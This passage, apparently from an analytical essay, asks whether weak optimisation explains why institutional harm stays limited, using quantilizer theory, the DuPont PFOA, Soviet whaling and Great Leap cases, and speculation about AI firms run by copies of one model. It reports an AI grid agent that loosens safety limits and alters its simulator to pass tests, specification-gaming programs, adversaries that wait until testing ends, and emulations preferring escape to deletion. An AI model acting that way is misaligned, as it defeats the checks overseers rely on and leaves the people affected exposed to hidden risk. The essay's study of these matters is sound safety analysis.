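A moderate amount of optimisation can even help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and welfare is the sum of the four. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The site's objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the others at 7, so welfare is 16. As the site shifts its efforts towards revenue and engagement, welfare rises to 20, when all four features equal 5. If the site continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, welfare falls to about 14, lower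 than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, welfare also rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two features the objective counted.

### When the model supports the claim

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit if two conditions hold. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very far. In the town example, the floor at zero keeps welfare from falling below 3.16. If welfare were the sum of the two goods' logarithms, it would fall without limit as the uncounted good ran out. The possible harm therefore depends heavily on what the objective omits. A firm that ignores its neighbours' view can do only limited harm, however hard it optimises, and far less than one that ignores whether their water is safe to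 drink.

The damage comes late only because the goods have diminishing returns. If a unit of the uncounted good were always worth twice as much as a unit of the counted one, each step would do equal damage, and stopping at 7 and 3 would prevent only three-fifths of the damage. Some damage also comes early. A fish stock may collapse once catches pass a moderate level, so a fleet that stops well short of the largest possible catch may still stop too late.

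The town example also assumes that nothing is wasted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a wasteful robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain, and that the only sure protection in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Real institutions waste a great deal. If one destroys four units of the uncounted good to gain two of the counted one, it ends up at 7 and 1, with a welfare of 3.65. This is worse than the result for a less wasteful institution that went all the way to 9 and 1, which has a welfare of 4.00. Incompetence therefore limits harm when it stops an institution from taking resources, but not when it makes the institution waste what it takes.

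Slowness may protect people better than waste does. In another version of the model, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that welfare then keeps rising for some time if the robot wastes nothing, the objective always lists the features the person currently cares about most, and the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. For example, if a ministry takes ten years to plan a road, residents have time to object. But this only works if people can still change the objective, and institutions often lobby against laws that would restrain them.

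### Harm from competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give newer formal support to the severity claim, though they write about AI, not institutions. In their example, a robot whose movements come from an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor. A superintelligent robot with a randomly generated objective would be far more dangerous, because it would rearrange the world to score highly, and people probably couldn't live in the result.

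Their more realistic example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get even one accepted.

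Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, people would have to supply an enormous amount of information to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. The amount grows with the information needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs in case some prove unattainable. For the grid agent, they suggest one outcome might take terabytes to specify and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. People cannot list every possible failure in advance, though they can correct any particular one once they notice it.

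People who can supply only a little information may do better with a weaker agent. Marklund and colleagues call this result "Goldilocks' Law". It establishes that pursuing some objective with some limited degree of optimisation gives better results than acting with no information. But it does not specify that degree, so it cannot show whether today's firms and states exceed it.

The proof also assumes that the objective never changes and depends only on outcomes, not methods. Its basic form further assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Institutions differ in each respect. Legislatures amend their objectives, laws forbid some methods regardless of the result, and an official who knows that poisoning one town was bad can infer that poisoning the next would be too.

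The mild side effects of weak optimisers may be poor evidence about strong ones. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways this can happen and argues that they tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger. The mildest is the effect of chance, as when a bakery promotes the salesman who had the luckiest month. The last is adversarial, where somebody or something deliberately manipulates the measure. Adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over, and those that a system's own search produces will not appear until the search is powerful. Weak optimisers would then look fairly safe whether or not stronger ones were dangerous.

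### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a weak optimiser with a provable limit on its expected harm. She called it a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between copying a person and maximising an objective. It works like this:

1. Estimate how likely a person would be to take each possible action.
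2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the objective.
3. Keep the top fraction *q*, measured by those ordinary probabilities.
4. Choose at random from what remains, in proportion to the ordinary probabilities.

Let *D(a)* be the ordinary probability of an action *a*, and *Q(a)* the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The actions that remain have a combined ordinary probability of *q*. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies each by 1/*q*, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

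Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let *c(a)* be the harm that an action does to things the objective omits, where *c(a)* is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all actions gives the limit on expected cost:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

Suppose a power company's ordinary practices carry a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a disaster that would cost £10 billion. The expected cost is £10,000 a year. A quantilizer that chose from the top tenth of those practices would have an expected cost of at most £100,000 a year, and one that chose from the top hundredth at most £1 million. A maximiser has no such limit, because if the best-scoring practice causes the disaster, the maximiser will choose it and the cost will be £10 billion.

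The limit holds even if nobody knows which practices are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. Choosing at random matters because the dangerous actions may be the ones that score best. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that receives false rewards in some states of the world. The agent chooses at random among the states whose apparent reward is above a cut-off, and it loses little if false rewards are rare. If one state in a hundred gives a false reward, the cut-off with the best guarantee is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But randomising would not help if the false rewards were themselves scattered at random, because an agent that sought the highest reward would then be no more likely to encounter them than one that chose at random.

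When ordinary conduct is the default, each extra bit of optimisation halves *q*, which doubles the limit on expected harm. This makes the severity claim precise, but only for systems that choose in this way. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, objects that quantilizing uses a lot of resources to gain few bits, so AI developers would probably do better to train bigger models for longer. A firm that restrained itself like a quantilizer might similarly lose business to one that did not.

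Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human players as the examples of ordinary conduct. Each task had an objective that an AI program could exploit. One program had to drive a car to a finishing line but was rewarded for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. Another controlled a hopping robot and was rewarded for leaning forward, so it made the robot lean until it fell over. A third played pinball and kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers.

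Full optimisers exploited the objective in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers by the designer's real standard. The quantilizers did substantially better than programs that imitated the human players only in the hopping task, and only when they chose from the top hundredth of the recordings. They did somewhat worse than the imitators in the other two tasks. So the experiments support avoiding extreme optimisation, but they give little reason to think that moderate optimisation improves on ordinary conduct.

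Carey also showed that the guarantee can fail if ordinary actions do a lot of good that the objective omits. Suppose a hospital ranks its doctors' habits by how many patients each habit lets them treat per hour. It may drop the long conversations in which doctors discover wrong diagnoses, and those conversations may have been offsetting the harm done by other habits.

### Why settling for good enough gives no limit

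Satisficing sounds much like quantilizing, but an extreme plan can meet a modest standard too.

Suppose a firm needs to save £10 million and has 1,000 ordinary plans to choose from, 100 of which would save enough. One of those 100 is to dump waste in the river, which would cost the town £100 million. The other 999 plans harm nobody. If the firm picked at random from all 1,000 plans, the expected cost to the town would be £100,000, compared with £1 million if it picked at random from the 100 adequate ones. This tenfold increase is the most that a quantilizer choosing from the top tenth of plans would allow.

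A satisficing firm might instead take the first adequate plan in the pile. If the finance department always puts the dumping plan on top, the firm will certainly dump the waste, and the expected cost is £100 million, 1,000 times the ordinary figure. If no firm has tried the plan before, its ordinary probability is zero, and no multiple of the ordinary cost limits the harm it might do. The baker was protected because she examined her routes in random order, not because she was willing to settle for an adequate one.

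MIRI also warns that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to meet a standard. A board that wants only modest growth might hire a ruthless chief executive and stop asking questions. A quantilizer avoids this if delegating to a maximiser counts as bizarre, but companies hire ruthless executives quite often. Even a firm with a modest target may take extreme measures to be *certain* of meeting it, such as driving out a rival who might interfere.

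A fixed standard can still reduce the temptation to cheat. A commenter on the forum post *when to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If higher scores always bring more money, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If teachers instead receive a fixed bonus when scores pass a threshold, good teachers who care about real learning can ignore the test and expect to earn the bonus anyway, though bad teachers will still teach to it. The reply is that nothing guarantees a limit on how far the teachers will exploit the test.

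### Ordinary harm, repeated harm and scale

The quantilizer's guarantee limits its harm only relative to that of ordinary conduct, which for many institutions is already harmful. A tobacco company that merely copied the rest of its industry would still sell cigarettes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute some of the clickbait, addiction and polarisation online to the pursuit of engagement, which is normal practice for recommendation systems. The limit is reassuring only where there are independent grounds for thinking that ordinary conduct is safe.

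Repeated decisions can weaken the guarantee further. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a dam failure will kill people only if the operator has cut both inspections and warning sirens. Ordinary managers independently make each cut with a probability of 1 per cent, so they make both with a probability of 1 in 10,000. An operator that chose from the top tenth of options in each decision could make each cut with a probability of 10 per cent, and both with a probability of 1 in 100. The risk would grow a hundredfold even though each decision stayed within its tenfold limit. If the harms from separate decisions only add up, the total stays within ten times the ordinary total.

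Several weak institutions can also combine to cause damage that none of them would cause alone. In the town example, suppose five small firms each move one unit from the uncounted good to the counted one. Together they use up the uncounted good completely, and the fifth firm's move does about 37 times as much damage as the first firm's.

Scale can do more damage than optimisation strength. If a village garage pours a litre of old oil down the drain each week, a chain of 10,000 garages with the same habit pours away 10,000 litres without searching any harder for ways to save money. A single garage that chose from the top tenth of ordinary practices would pour away at most ten litres a week on average. Marklund and colleagues' point that random behaviour is harmless fits a robot on the floor, which controls nothing. For the same reason, it applies poorly to institutions that already have great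 power, such as an army, which would still have its weapons if it acted at random.

The models therefore support a comparative version of the severity claim. If two institutions have the same power, objective and surroundings, and neither wastes the resources it takes, the one that optimises harder will often have worse side effects, especially as optimisation nears the extreme. This does not establish that weak optimisation is the reason institutions have not wrecked the world.

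### Four explanations of the record

There are at least four possible explanations for why institutional harm has stayed limited, and they predict the worst cases in different places.

| Explanation | What limits the harm | Where to expect the worst harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimisation | The institution fails to find or carry out the most damaging plans | Where it searches hard for ways to reach a single goal |
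| Limited power | It lacks the money, staff or weapons | In the largest institutions, even badly run ones |
| Human refusal | Members will not carry out some plans | Where the victims are strangers, or staff cannot see the harm |
| Outside checks | Courts, rivals, customers or voters intervene | Where outsiders cannot detect or punish the harm |

Arbital offers some support for each of them. It describes corporations as poor strategists whose members pull in different directions. It also points out that each corporation faces others of equal size, governments, trading partners, an opinionated public and larger alliances, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. These groups limit its relative power and provide outside checks.

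Arbital argues that even tobacco companies consist of people who might refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them along with everyone else. It says a board could conceivably trap itself into such a plan, but that this would not be typical of corporations. The argument is strongest for harms that reach the people giving and following the orders. Cigarettes mostly harm customers, and slowly, so employees can keep selling them without endangering themselves.

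The explanations also overlap. Arbital observes that the law and public opinion often act on managers personally. A company might gain from having a rival's chief executive assassinated, but the people who arranged the murder would risk prison and receive only part of the benefit. A company whose managers reject profitable crimes for this reason looks like a weak optimiser, but the cause is an outside check. Separating the two explanations would require finding an institution that lost its outside checks while its internal organisation stayed the same. If its conduct quickly became much worse, poor coordination had not been the main restraint.

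Weak optimisation may also help to keep the other restraints in place. Regulators, rivals and reluctant employees are obstacles to an institution's plans, and a stronger optimiser would be better at getting round them. For example, a furniture maker whose departments cannot agree on how many colours to sell is unlikely to coordinate well enough to gain control of its regulator, even if it would profit from doing so.

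## What three cases of severe institutional harm show

Some institutions are much better organised than the furniture maker. DuPont, an American chemical company, helped shape the law governing its chemicals and hired former regulators to deal with their old colleagues, while one of its plants polluted the drinking water of nearby towns. The Soviet whaling fleets hid the true size of their catch from an international commission for decades. During China's Great Leap Forward, provincial leaders took so much grain from the countryside that millions of people starved.

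These cases can show how weak or strong optimisation contributed to severe harm, but not how often it does so. All three are well known because they went badly, and a fair test would also include institutions that pursued their objectives just as hard and did little damage. The cases also leave out companies that successfully hid their pollution. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, make no claim about how common DuPont's conduct is. They chose the company partly because its reputation for science and long-term thinking made it an unlikely offender.

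### DuPont and the price of getting caught

From 1951 DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the river, the air and the ground. The chemical does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood.

Shapira and Zingales, a law professor and an economist, used thousands of internal documents that came out in later lawsuits to work out what DuPont's staff knew. By the early 1960s the company's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont about a study in which unborn rats exposed to the chemical developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two of the babies had similar defects. The company moved women out of the unit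 but told neither the authorities nor its neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from their own homes and from public fountains in the area, and the samples contained PFOA.

That May, the heads of nine business units met legal and scientific staff to choose between three options. Shapira and Zingales estimated what each would cost the company, in 1984 values:

| Option | Estimated cost to DuPont |
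|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | About $1.1 billion in lost profits |
| Keep using it and burn the waste | About $19 million |
| Keep using it and change nothing | About $100 million, but only if somebody caught the company |

DuPont's medical and legal departments favoured stopping the use of PFOA, but the business executives feared for a very profitable product. The company kept using PFOA without an incinerator and more than doubled production.

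The $19 million is based on a memo's estimate, written about the meeting, that the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The $100 million is based on the more than $1.1 billion that DuPont eventually paid, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Payments that far off counted for little at the interest rates of the time. At the 9.8 per cent discount rate that Shapira and Zingales use, the $670 million DuPont paid in 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984.

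If *p* is the chance that somebody catches the company and makes it pay, polluting costs less than burning the waste when:

p × $100 million < $19 million

Polluting was therefore cheaper as long as *p* was below 19 per cent. If the payments had come due ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the threshold would have been 7.4 per cent.

The incinerator was clearly the better choice for society. Shapira and Zingales put the social cost of the pollution at $369 million, counting only medical treatment and lost lives from six diseases among the 70,000 people closest to the plant. Even this deliberately low figure is nearly twenty times the cost of the incinerator.

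Nobody knows what chance of getting caught the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19 per cent, because DuPont had to pay only after a series of unlikely events:

- The farmers who first sued found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their documents.
- A DuPont lawyer wrote candid personal e-mails about PFOA, not realising that the company's servers stored them.
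- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The residents' lawyers spent $70 million of a settlement on blood tests and interviews, which made possible a study of about 65,000 people.

If these events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen only about 6 per cent of the time.

But almost any particular route to discovery looks improbable once someone multiplies the chances of its steps, and outsiders might have caught DuPont another way. A 3M employee, for instance, reported concerns about the chemical to the regulator. There is better evidence that an executive in 1984 could reasonably have expected a company to keep chemical risks quiet. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency briefly let companies report such risks late without full penalties, and it received 11,000 reports,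 about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting "may very well have been" the best decision for shareholders, and call it rational from the company's point of view. They do not show that anybody at the meeting made this calculation. They also assume that the incinerator would have removed all risk of having to pay for the pollution, although the plant had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years. If DuPont would have had to pay for the earlier pollution anyway, the incinerator was worth even less to the company.

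### How competent was DuPont?

Shapira and Zingales said in the abstract of an earlier version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* that they could rule out bad governance as a cause. The later version makes this harder to accept. None of the documents they saw shows the chief executive or the directors taking part in decisions about PFOA, and the lawyer who sued DuPont came to believe that the chief executive he questioned had not known the most damaging facts. The memo about the 1984 meeting omitted important findings and recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels of PFOA was harmless. If a well-run firm had decided to take such a risk, its leaders would presumably have known about it.

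DuPont's staff were much better at protecting the decision than at making it. An in-house lawyer held workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA. In 1991 company scientists asked for money to study the chemical's effects further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". When 3M stopped making PFOA, DuPont started making its own. A team jointly appointed by DuPont and the state regulator raised the acceptable level of PFOA in water from 1 part per billion to 150.

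Releasing waste untreated is the cheapest way to get rid of it, and obvious enough that even a weak optimiser will think of it. DuPont needed skill mainly to keep outsiders from finding out about the releases and stopping them. The severity claim fits this part of the case well, since better concealment made the harm last longer, and a careless lawyer's e-mails helped to end it.

A family of farmers near the plant sued after their cattle died, and a class action by residents followed. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists linked DuPont's PFOA to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, and by 2013 the company had stopped using it. The people in charge in 1984 lost very little. By 2003, when serious press coverage began, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that blamed any of the business executives by name. A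 leader who expected to leave before the company faced the consequences had little reason to spend money on an incinerator.

### Whales and the Soviet plan

Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* contrasts Soviet whaling with crimes such as poaching and toxic dumping, in which the criminals gain a lot at little risk. DuPont's pollution earned it money, but it is much less clear what the Soviet Union gained from whaling.

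The Soviet Union signed an international convention in 1946 that restricted whaling and protected some species entirely. Two years later, its fleets began to break the rules on a huge scale. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) compares the real catches with the official ones, using declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists. It estimates that Soviet whalers killed more than 530,000 whales and left about a third of them out of their reports.

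| Catch | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic, all species | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| Antarctic humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| North Pacific, all species | 169,615 | 194,177 |
| North Pacific right whales | 11 | 681 |

Even small catches could do the most damage where few whales were left. Earlier whalers had already depleted the North Pacific right whale, and a later estimate put the number remaining in the eastern North Pacific at about 30.

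The false reports caused further harm. The Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific but reported most of them as males. The international commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum legal size from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch the smaller females instead. This increased the hunting pressure on females, which the Soviet fleets had depleted most.

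The fleets' objective was the output target in the state plan. Crews who met or exceeded it earned a bonus of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and those who fell short could easily lose their well-paid jobs. Planners often set the next year's target at whatever the fleet had just achieved. A crew that beat its target by 10 per cent every year would need almost twice as many whales after seven years. Like the baker who earned a bonus for each loaf, the crews neglected what the bonus did not reward, including the survival of the whales.

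In 1966, one North Pacific fleet caught 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them against the rules, and still missed its target. The following year, Moscow pressed the fleet to catch more baleen whales, the group that includes humpback and right whales, to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution. The whalers could not find enough baleen whales elsewhere, so they killed 126 right whales in the Sea of Okhotsk.

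### A divided state with powerful fleets

The Soviet state did not pursue a consistent policy on whales. The same ministry was responsible for meeting whaling targets and protecting whale stocks. In 1968 inspectors with the North Pacific fleet received two telegrams at the same time. One, from a senior official, condemned the killing of undersized whales, and the other suggested that the fleet produce an extra 12,000 tons. The inspectors obeyed the first and warned the captains, who began to avoid nursing females and caught nothing for three days. The ministry then told the inspectors to help the fleet meet its target by any means necessary.

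In a secret 1962 report, government scientists had already warned that five seasons of hunting had almost wiped out three humpback stocks off Australia and New Zealand. At the time, the state was adding more factory ships and using up the whales its own future targets depended on.

According to the online magazine Inverse, Soviet whalers worked so fast that they wasted much of the fat and meat, and the industry was probably never profitable. Ivashchenko and Clapham are more cautious about profit. Some internal reports described the large new fleets as profitable until the end of the 1960s, but it is hard to say what profit meant in an economy where the state set the prices. Two historians calculated in 1982 that whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much to produce as to buy. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject the comparison, partly because it relies on the false catch figures.

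Whaling on this scale may have made more sense than it seems. Officials told anyone who asked that if a Soviet ship spared a whale, a capitalist one would kill it. This was propaganda, but the problem is real for any resource that several countries share. A perfectly united Soviet state might also have decided to catch as many whales as it could before its rivals did, though it would have had no reason to throw the meat away.

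Officials in Moscow disagreed about the rules, but this did little to restrain the fleets, because the target took precedence when the two conflicted. The ships were extremely effective. Scientists reported that in one season only the factory ship's capacity to process whales limited the catch. The Soviet state had low relative coherence on whaling, but its fleets had enough absolute coherence to empty large parts of the ocean of whales.

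Large-scale illegal hunting stopped in 1972, when the commission began placing international observers on the fleets, which the Soviet Union had opposed for years. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Soviet whalers still illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the scheme, and some crew members distracted the observer while others cut up a forbidden catch. As whales grew scarce and the ships aged, the state retired most of its remaining fleets. It ended whaling in 1987, five years after the commission voted for a moratorium.

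### Grain and promotion in the Great Leap

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. It depended on grain from the countryside. Officials exaggerated their harvests to show their enthusiasm, and the state raised its demands to match. Peasants then had to hand over grain they needed to eat. By some estimates, more than thirty million people had died by 1961.

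Some provinces took far more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributed much of the difference to provincial leaders' career prospects under the nomenklatura, the Communist Party's system for filling important posts. Full members of the party's Central Committee ranked below the Politburo, the small group at the top of the party, and above the committee's alternate members. *Displays of Loyalty…* (Farley, 2011) explains that a full member had little hope of rising further, because founders of the party and veterans of its wars held most of the roughly twenty Politburo seats. An alternate could still hope to become a full member, a promotion that brought much more power and privilege.

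Kung and Chen found that provinces under alternate members suffered more than those under full members, as would be expected if ambition drove leaders to take grain. Their measure of excessive procurement was about 3 per cent higher in the provinces under alternate members. They estimated that this raised the death rate by about 1.11 per thousand, which in a province of 30 million people would mean about 33,000 more deaths a year. They also estimated that political rank alone explained about 17 per cent of the excess death rate, which would leave most of it to other causes.

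This would be an unusually direct test of the severity claim. The provinces all belonged to one state and pursued the same campaign at the same time, and none had a free press or independent courts, but their leaders differed in how much they stood to gain by pushing harder. The comparison would still not be an experiment, because the party did not assign leaders to provinces at random. It might, for example, have sent more ambitious people to places where it expected to collect more grain.

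The figures may be wrong. The article appeared in the American Political Science Review, whose editors warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that it might contain errors that made its core findings unreliable. They mentioned inaccurate descriptions of some of the statistical models and mistakes in compiling or calculating the indicators. Kung and Chen say the original data are no longer available, so nobody can check them. The editors referred readers to two re-examinations from 2014, one by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, and the other by Kung.

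Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a different method. He compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. These leaders should be much alike apart from their membership, so a jump in procurement there would probably reflect the difference in status. He again found that status affected how much grain leaders took. This gives the idea some support, but Kung was defending a conclusion he had helped to reach, and the editors did not treat his paper as settling the matter. The estimates of 3 per cent and 1.11 per thousand should carry little weight.

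Fear may have mattered as much as ambition. Shortly before the Great Leap, the party's Anti-Rightist Campaign had purged many officials for disloyalty. Those who kept their posts, whatever their rank, had good reason to report huge harvests. Either motive would have made officials push harder towards the same target, but only ambition would have made alternates push hardest.

Central leaders had to reverse the policy themselves. From late 1960 they reduced the state's demands for grain, began importing it and let peasants farm small private plots again. They had been slow to act partly because the officials who could have told them about the hunger were reporting record harvests.

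### How the four explanations fare

The four explanations for why institutional harm usually stays limited fit these cases unevenly.

| Explanation | DuPont | Soviet whaling | Great Leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak optimisation | Skilful concealment prolonged the harm, and carelessness helped to end it | Conflicting orders did not protect the whales | False reports made the famine worse |
| Limited power | The firm could harm people near its plant without anyone's consent | Catches rose as the state added ships | The state could take grain from the whole country |
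| Human refusal | Some staff objected, but none went to the regulator | Inspectors and scientists objected, and the ministry overruled them | Officials who objected risked their careers |
| Outside checks | Lawsuits and publicity eventually worked | Observers ended most illegal hunting | No court or free press could intervene |

Outside checks, or their absence, explain the DuPont and whaling cases best. Both institutions did the most harm while outsiders could not see what they were doing, and both changed their conduct after outsiders gained access to documents or ships. But the checks took decades to work, and the institutions caused much of the delay. The lack of outside checks also helps explain why the famine became so severe, but not the differences between provinces, which all lacked the same protections.

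Power explains how large the harm was better than it explains why the harm happened. In the North Pacific, the Soviet catch of sperm whales rose from 3,269 in 1961, when there were two whaling operations, to 15,205 in 1966, when there were four fleets. The whalers' methods and aims had hardly changed. China's government could cause hunger across the whole country because it controlled the food supply of hundreds of millions of people.

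Refusal did little to prevent harm in any of the cases, even at DuPont, where employees were personally at risk and had taken contaminated water from their own taps. The harm was slow and uncertain, and the company was the largest employer in the area. One employee later admitted keeping quiet because the job supported a family.

The record on weak optimisation is mixed. DuPont fits the severity claim, though the harmful plan itself took no great skill to find. The Great Leap also fits if Kung and Chen are right in their basic finding that the leaders with the most to gain from pushing harder did more damage. But the whaling fleets and the Chinese provinces belonged to badly coordinated states that still did enormous harm. The comparative version of the claim applies only to institutions that do not waste what they take, and these two states wasted a great deal. They pushed their officials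 hard to meet a numerical target and paid little attention to whether the target still served its purpose.

Whether better coordination would have helped depends largely on whether the institution was also harming itself. The Soviet Union needed whales to meet its later targets, and China needed living farmers for the next harvest, so a state with accurate information and a longer view would have had selfish reasons to stop sooner. DuPont's self-interest did not protect its neighbours in this way. Even if the company had been better organised, its executives would have had little financial reason to build the incinerator, and its lawyer would probably have left less of a record in e-mails.

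## Why unified AI agents might optimise harder

People limit how well any institution can organise itself, because they have their own aims, pass on messages badly, get tired and retire. Premise 3 is that unified AI agents would lack these limits, mainly because software can be copied. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over human ones, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discusses what would happen if people could copy human minds as software. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a hypothetical company in which every worker and manager is an AI system.

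They were all reasoning about future systems that could do almost any human job, and none reported an experiment. Patel was 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

### Copies with a common aim

Bostrom used the term *copy clan* for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. He argued that large human groups waste effort because giving all their members the same purpose is nearly impossible, and that a copy clan would avoid this problem. If one program ran both the sales team and the factory at the furniture maker, it could work out how many colours of chair were worth making and would have no reason to favour either department.

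Patel applies the idea to management at Google, where chief executive Sundar Pichai cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. An AI version of Pichai could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers with copies of itself, which would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation according to one strategy. Patel expects no principal-agent problem between these copies and the firm.

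But identical programs can have conflicting aims. If a program's only goal is to keep itself running, two copies of it will compete for the last place on a server. A reader of Robin Hanson's blog made a similar point about Shulman's paper, arguing that if every copy puts the individual first, sharing that value will not unite them.

This problem is especially serious for Shulman, because the copies he considers begin as people. A *whole brain emulation* would be software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. He called a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims a *superorganism*. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times, but an emulation that cared about its own survival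 would rather escape than be deleted.

He gave several reasons why emulations might accept deletion. Some people believe they survive as long as somebody with their memories and character does. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Even a fairly selfish emulation would have reason to make its copies unselfish. If A makes two copies, B and C, and cares about both equally, A is likely to get more of what it wants when B and C also care about each other.

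Shulman expected competition to favour such groups. If anyone can copy workers cheaply, wages will fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware the workers run on. A group that produces even slightly more per computer can then outbid everyone else for computers. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended this argument to intelligent software in general.

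### How experience could pull copies apart

Copies that start with a common aim may lose it as their experiences diverge. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a new one from the same saved state.

Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance per week of drifting away from the common aim. If a company runs 10,000 copies and resets them every week, about 100 will have drifted by the end of each week. If it resets them once a year, about 4,100 will have drifted by the end of the year. But copies reset every week never have more than a week's experience of their jobs.

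Bostrom's account of memory sharing suggests a way to keep the experience that copies gain. A billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases every hour, so that each copy knew whatever any of them had learned. This works best if a mind stores its knowledge separately from its aims. If learning about a job changes a copy's aims, sharing its memories could spread the change to the others.

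In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson took Shulman to be assuming that a mind's values fit in a small file, which every part of a large system could use with almost no extra resources. Hanson replied that values may be bound up with the rest of a mind, so that parts which adapt to different circumstances develop different values as well as different skills. Finding and correcting these differences might take a lot of resources.

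Specialisation makes it harder for an AI firm to stay unified. Patel expects a central AI to send out specialised copies made by *distillation* (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and then merge what they learn into itself. Hanson argued that there may be no easy way to merge minds that have adapted to different tasks. The copy that does best on average may do each task much worse than a specialist would. An AI firm that needs specialists may therefore end up divided into departments, as human firms are.

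Hanson also observed that evolution and human organisations have produced strong common loyalties in small groups but much weaker ones in large groups. He accepted that workers copied from one trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to agree, but saw no particular reason to expect this to extend much further. This history is weaker evidence about software, because software can be restored from a saved state and people can't.

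### What copies can tell each other

In Patel's firm, AI systems communicate through *latent representations*, the numbers a model works with internally before it produces words. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In the earlier example of Williamson's model, if copies kept 99 per cent of the leader's intent at each handover rather than 90 per cent, 94 per cent would remain after six handovers rather than 53 per cent.

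Bostrom was more careful about this than Patel. He noted that minds can transfer memories directly only if they store them in a standard format, so the method would not work between some machine intelligences, or among the first brain emulations.

Even perfect communication passes on only what some part of the firm already knows. If a bakery loses customers because a bus stop has moved, head office will not learn the reason until someone local notices the move and sees that it matters. The firm also has to decide who needs to know. Suppose a million copies each write 1,000 words a day about what they have learned. If every copy reads everything, the firm has to process a million billion words a day, and doubling the number of copies would quadruple the total. The copies would have to send summaries instead, which leave things out. Patel suggests in a footnote that AI firms may want to restrict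 messages, because a restriction forces the sender to work out what is important.

Hanson pointed out that a group can have exactly the same values and still coordinate badly, much as the airline's departments did.

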